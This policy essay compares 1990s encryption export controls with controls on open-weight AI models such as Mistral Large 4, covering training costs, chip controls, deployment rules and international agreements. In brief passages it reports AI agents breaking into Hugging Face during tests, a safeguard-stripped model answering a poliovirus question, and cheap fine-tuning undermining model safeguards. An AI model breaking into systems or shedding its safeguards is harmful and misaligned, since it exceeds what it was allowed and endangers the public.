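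Others think the precedent does not transfer, because a capable model requires scarce chips and a large budget. Gomes (2026) partly agrees in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He thinks restricting the distribution of weights will not work, because they resemble encryption more than centrifuges, but that governments can still control the hardware that trains and runs them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can work at the right chokepoints. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of AI, points out that existing rules already cover many components of AI systems, and emphasizes training data most.

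The best figures for the view that the encryption precedent does not apply come from Woodward and Rogoyski, although they do not draw that conclusion. The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and on that trend a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for such models. Representative Gejdenson said in 1997 that creating a cipher took only a decent mathematician with a laptop, which is not true of creating a model with a trillion parameters.

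In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the enforcement problem to companies and customers beyond the reach of American law, rather than to copying or cost. His remedy is international cooperation, particularly with China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes a draft treaty that would limit the computing used in training. RAND, a research organization, also called coordination with foreign partners critical, in a comment quoted in *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency. RAND said that anyone trying to control open models should consider which foreign actors could re-create them.

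The Clinton administration's conduct supports this third view. It admitted in 1997 that American controls could not succeed alone, and it relaxed them after France and the European Union had moved to loosen theirs. If most governments had adopted key recovery, foreign companies would have had far fewer strong products to sell without it. But the 1990s don't show whether an agreement would have worked, because governments never reached one that covered free software.

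### Making a model and keeping it current

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips, less than 4 percent of the 100,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski describe as the standard cluster for frontier AI development. A cluster of that size costs three to five billion dollars.

Small developers can still reach the leaders' current level of performance, but later. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. On that trend, a level that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 27 months, so a developer with a tenth of a leader's computing power should be about that far behind. The Chinese open models that the American government tested were only six to eight months behind, so their developers either have more than a tenth of the leaders' computing power or save computing in some other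 way, such as training on the answers of leading models.

High training costs limit the number of suppliers. The industry's survey found encryption products in 35 countries in 1999, while few countries have a company that could train a model like Large 4. Having so few suppliers makes it easier to control chips or negotiate with the companies, but it doesn't restrict a model that has already been published. People who download Large 4 pay for storage and for chips to run it, but not for training. The argument from cost is therefore much stronger for models that do not exist yet.

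Models also go out of date, while ciphers with long keys do not. Trying every 128-bit key is as infeasible now as it was when IDEA appeared, even though better ciphers have been invented since. A foreign supplier of encryption had to catch up only once, but Mistral has to catch up again after every major American release. Delay is therefore worth more than it was in the encryption dispute, because a control on the best closed models denies foreigners a capability until an open model matches it. Mistral is improving quickly too, and reports that three weeks of further training raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench from 28 to 41 percent.

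For some dangers, though, a model's being out of date is little protection. An old model becomes less useful for breaking into well-maintained systems as defenders fix software flaws, but nobody can fix human biology in the same way. MacCarthy recounts that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus, and that the model answered. MacCarthy does not report whether the answer was any good. But a model that can give real help with such a project will still be able to after better models are released.

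### Downloads, misuse and recall

The encryption controls never stopped Americans from importing foreign products. If an AI regime likewise restricted only exports, a company in Chicago could use Large 4 freely, while an American developer would need a license to send a similar model to France. Preventing dangerous uses at home would be harder. NTIA wrote that a state that prohibits open weights must somehow keep its own citizens from models published elsewhere, and that this means restricting websites. The FBI asked for a comparable rule on imported encryption in 1997 and did not get it.

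MacCarthy thinks such a ban could work reasonably well, since most people would get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. The size of the files also supports his view, because few people will privately share a file as big as Large 4, whereas Karn's ciphers fit on a diskette. But a ban would not remove copies that people already had. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states without their own leading models to keep lawfully obtained weights, and the capacity to run them, in case somebody cuts off the source.

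The politics are also difficult. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would ban importing AI models from China or exporting them there, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. In July 2026, after reports that the administration might restrict Chinese open models, the Little Tech Association wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. The administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open models, which MacCarthy attributes partly to this campaign.

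A license requirement for publishing weights domestically could also be challenged in court, as Bernstein challenged the encryption rules. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Judges protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read model weights for that purpose, so the government might find the requirement easier to defend than the encryption rules of the 1990s.

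The biggest difference may be how much leakage each policy can tolerate. The NSA still benefited if most people, though not all, kept using weak encryption, so officials could dismiss foreign products that few people used. A foreign AI model with few users would be harder to dismiss if one of them could use it to cause a catastrophe.

Partial controls can still be useful, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100,000 people would run a dangerous model, that one in 10,000 of them would try to cause a catastrophe with it, and that all who try succeed. That makes ten catastrophes on average. A control that kept the model from 90 percent of all users would reduce the average to one, leaving a 63 percent chance of at least one. If only one user in ten million would try, the same control would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Nobody knows which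 case is closer to the truth. Both also assume that the control stops dangerous people as often as harmless ones, whereas the encryption controls stopped dangerous people much less often.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates the people whom a restriction affects. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal a model or find a foreign one. Defenders with small budgets usually take longer. Opportunists have hardly any other route. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, so that the share still without one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the group's rate. With his baseline rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, the position one year after a developer withholds a model is this:

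| Group | Share with a substitute after one year | Share that publication would newly equip |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists (rate near zero) | about 0% | about 100% |

The rates are illustrative rather than measured, and the order of the first two groups depends entirely on them. The table still shows whom foreign weights affect most. For a foreign intelligence service, Large 4 was probably one option among several. A criminal with little money and no contacts may have gained a capability he could not otherwise have had. In the encryption debate, by contrast, the agencies mostly worried that good defaults would protect criminals too lazy to look for a foreign program.

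Nobody can withdraw Large 4 now that its weights are public, just as nobody could withdraw PGP after June 1991. The last chance to withdraw Large 4 was during the 23 days in October when Mistral let people use the model but kept the weights private. Users can also change a published model. Gomes cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to undermine a model's safeguards. The test included a closed model that customers could train further, so closed models are also vulnerable, but their developers can stop offering the service.

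### The 1979 test applied to Mistral Large 4

The foreign availability test in the Export Administration Act of 1979 has no legal force for open model weights, but it shows how much it matters where an export control regime sets its limit.

An American licensing regime could take two forms. One would require a license to publish or export any model at the level of the best closed models, such as Claude Opus 5.5. The other would set the limit at 10^24 training operations, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* does. Large 4 probably took about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, 17 times that limit. Under either form, an American company applying for a license could argue that Large 4 is a foreign equivalent.

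| Question | Limit at the closed frontier, for an American model equal to Claude Opus 5.5 | Limit of 10^24 operations, for an American model equal to Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact? | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficient quantity? | Yes, for anyone with the chips to run it | Yes, for anyone with the chips to run it |
| Comparable quality? | No | Yes |
| Is the control ineffective? | No | Yes, for keeping that level of ability from foreigners |

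Large 4 counts as available because France does not require an export license for the weights. If France required one in cooperation with the United States, the model would ordinarily stop counting as available. Sufficient quantity is a little harder to establish than it was for SSLeay, because anyone can copy the file but running it takes several data-center chips. A control meant to keep a hostile state from running a hundred thousand copies at once might therefore survive.

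The first case depends on quality, and graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's so often that an American company could not plausibly call the two models comparable. The statute also refers to "sufficient" quality, which could lead to a different answer because a criminal attacking a badly defended network may not need the best model.

If open models stay six to eight months behind the leading models, someone could publish weights for a model as capable as Claude Opus 5.5 around the spring of 2027. The license requirement for Claude Opus 5.5 would then fail the foreign availability test, though a requirement for the leading model at that time would still pass.

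In the second case, Large 4 matches the American model by assumption, so the control keeps nothing from a buyer in Brazil but does keep an American company from competing with Mistral. With the lower limit, the control fails only for models between 10^24 operations and the level of the best foreign weights. Many models are in that range, since between 50 and 100 had already passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. An American model equal to Claude Opus 5.5 would need a license under this regime too, and the availability of Large 4 would be no better an argument for releasing it.

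The purpose of the control matters here as much as it did for encryption. The treaty proposal aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any existing model. A country outside the treaty with enough chips to train much larger models would defeat that aim, but the existence of Large 4 does not. The 1979 test covers items already on offer, so it does not measure a country's capacity to train such models.

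### Raising the limit as open models improve

An export control regime could exempt any model no stronger than the best one whose weights are already published. The American rule of January 2025 would have done roughly this, and the National Research Council had proposed something similar for encryption key lengths. Such an exemption would be easy to administer and would spare American companies from losing sales over controls that don't improve security. But it would let the most permissive supplier in the world decide what everyone may have. If a regime controlled a model because it could help someone develop pathogens, it would have to lift the control as soon as anyone else published weights with the same ability.

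Experience in the 1990s suggests that a government should not rely on raising an export limit by hand, since the administration dropped its conditions on 56-bit exports only after EFF had broken a 56-bit key. China has proposed limits that might partly avoid this problem. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft controls of October 2026 cover models with at least two trillion parameters or 10^26 training operations, and models among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The top-ten limit never needs raising as models improve, although somebody has to decide which leaderboards count.

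For Commey, the delay is useful only if defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If deployment takes three months on average and attackers find substitutes at his baseline rate, a seven-month delay would give defenders a head start 76 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the 23 days between Mistral's preview and its release.

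### Controlling chips

If the argument from cost is right, chips are the obvious thing to control. The council found in 1996 that export controls had worked better on encryption hardware than on software, and chips are harder to copy than either. Chip controls could also restrict a developer of Mistral's size. At the speed assumed earlier, Mistral's 3,800 newer Nvidia chips equal about 9,500 H100s. That is nearly thirteen times the computing power that the Commerce Department's November rule lets a data center supply to Chinese companies without a license.

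But France is an ally, and the November rule does not restrict it. Extending such a limit to French companies would confirm what President Macron said in June about the switch. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the likely reaction to Europe's decision to build the Galileo satellite navigation system because it did not trust the United States to leave GPS on. The encryption controls had the same effect on a smaller scale, as foreign projects excluded American code and programmers so that American rules would not apply. Europe has no substitute for Nvidia's chips yet, so the pressure might work for some years, but it would increasingly damage goodwill.

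The government is already preparing to pressure other countries. It said it would watch for those that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or new license requirements, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that supplying computing power was not an export. It also notes that the department's announcement credited the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, a sign of disagreement within the government.

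Smuggling also limits the effect of export controls. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure for a large cluster implies a full cost of $30,000 to $50,000 a chip. At that price, $160 million would buy 3,200 to 5,300 chips, roughly as many as Mistral used, though the smuggled chips were an older type. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, published in August 2026, concludes that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. This seems right, though nobody knows how close the Chinese models would be if their developers had been free to buy any chip.

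Gomes wants new chips to keep signed records of large training runs, let the most capable models run only on approved machines, and lose some of their abilities if they miss regular check-ins with an oversight body. He admits that older chips would stay outside the system for years and that governments could misuse it. The system also resembles key recovery. Foreign customers disliked encryption that the US government might open, and they would presumably dislike chips that it might slow down, so Gomes wants several governments to approve any slowdown together.

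### Regulating deployment

Governments could accept that the weights are public and regulate the companies that host or use them. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term danger comes from how companies host and use models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were running in OpenAI's own tests, so rules about releasing models to the public would not have prevented the break-in. The Little Tech Association also prefers rules tied to capability, users and deployment over rules against publication.

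The experience with encryption is encouraging because most people used whatever an institution chose for them, such as a bank with Brokat's software or a hosting company that turned on HTTPS. Rules for cloud companies and large businesses would likewise cover most uses of Large 4 without restricting the weights themselves. They would cover more than a comparable rule for SSLeay could have, because few people own the chips to run the full model and the rest have to rent them.

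Such rules miss the people who worry governments most. Someone who compresses the model to fit a powerful desktop computer doesn't need a cloud company. Gomes adds that the European Union's new product liability law exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity, and that liability does little about misuse by people who are not in business. The rules would also affect defenders. Unlike a criminal with his own machine, a hospital's security team would have to explain its requests to a cloud provider.

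### Bringing allies in

Talks with the countries that supply open weights would have one advantage over Aaron's, because they would need fewer governments. He needed dozens, since almost any country could produce a strong cipher program. An agreement that included the United States, China and France would cover nearly all of the strongest open weights today.

China may have its own reasons to restrict publication. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft controls of October 16 already require companies to register certain transfers before export, though it is not clear what counts as exporting a model. If Beijing requires licenses to export its best weights, Mistral will become more important to customers and to anyone trying to restrict the supply of open weights.

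France would want something in return. In 2024 NTIA listed it among the countries that actively support open models, and its government has little reason to rely on American promises after the June directive. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guaranteed access to leading closed models, which suggests a possible bargain. The United States would promise not to cut off France's access, and France would review Mistral's strongest models before release. Aaron never had much like that to offer. MacCarthy would make safety reviews a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give a company like Mistral a reason to cooperate even if its government does not.

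The clause on published weights would be the hardest to negotiate. The Wassenaar states left public-domain software exempt in 1998, so free encryption programs kept spreading. An AI agreement with the same exemption would bind Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret, but leave Mistral free to publish. Without the exemption, France would have to restrict the feature Mistral advertises most, which is that nobody can cut off its customers.
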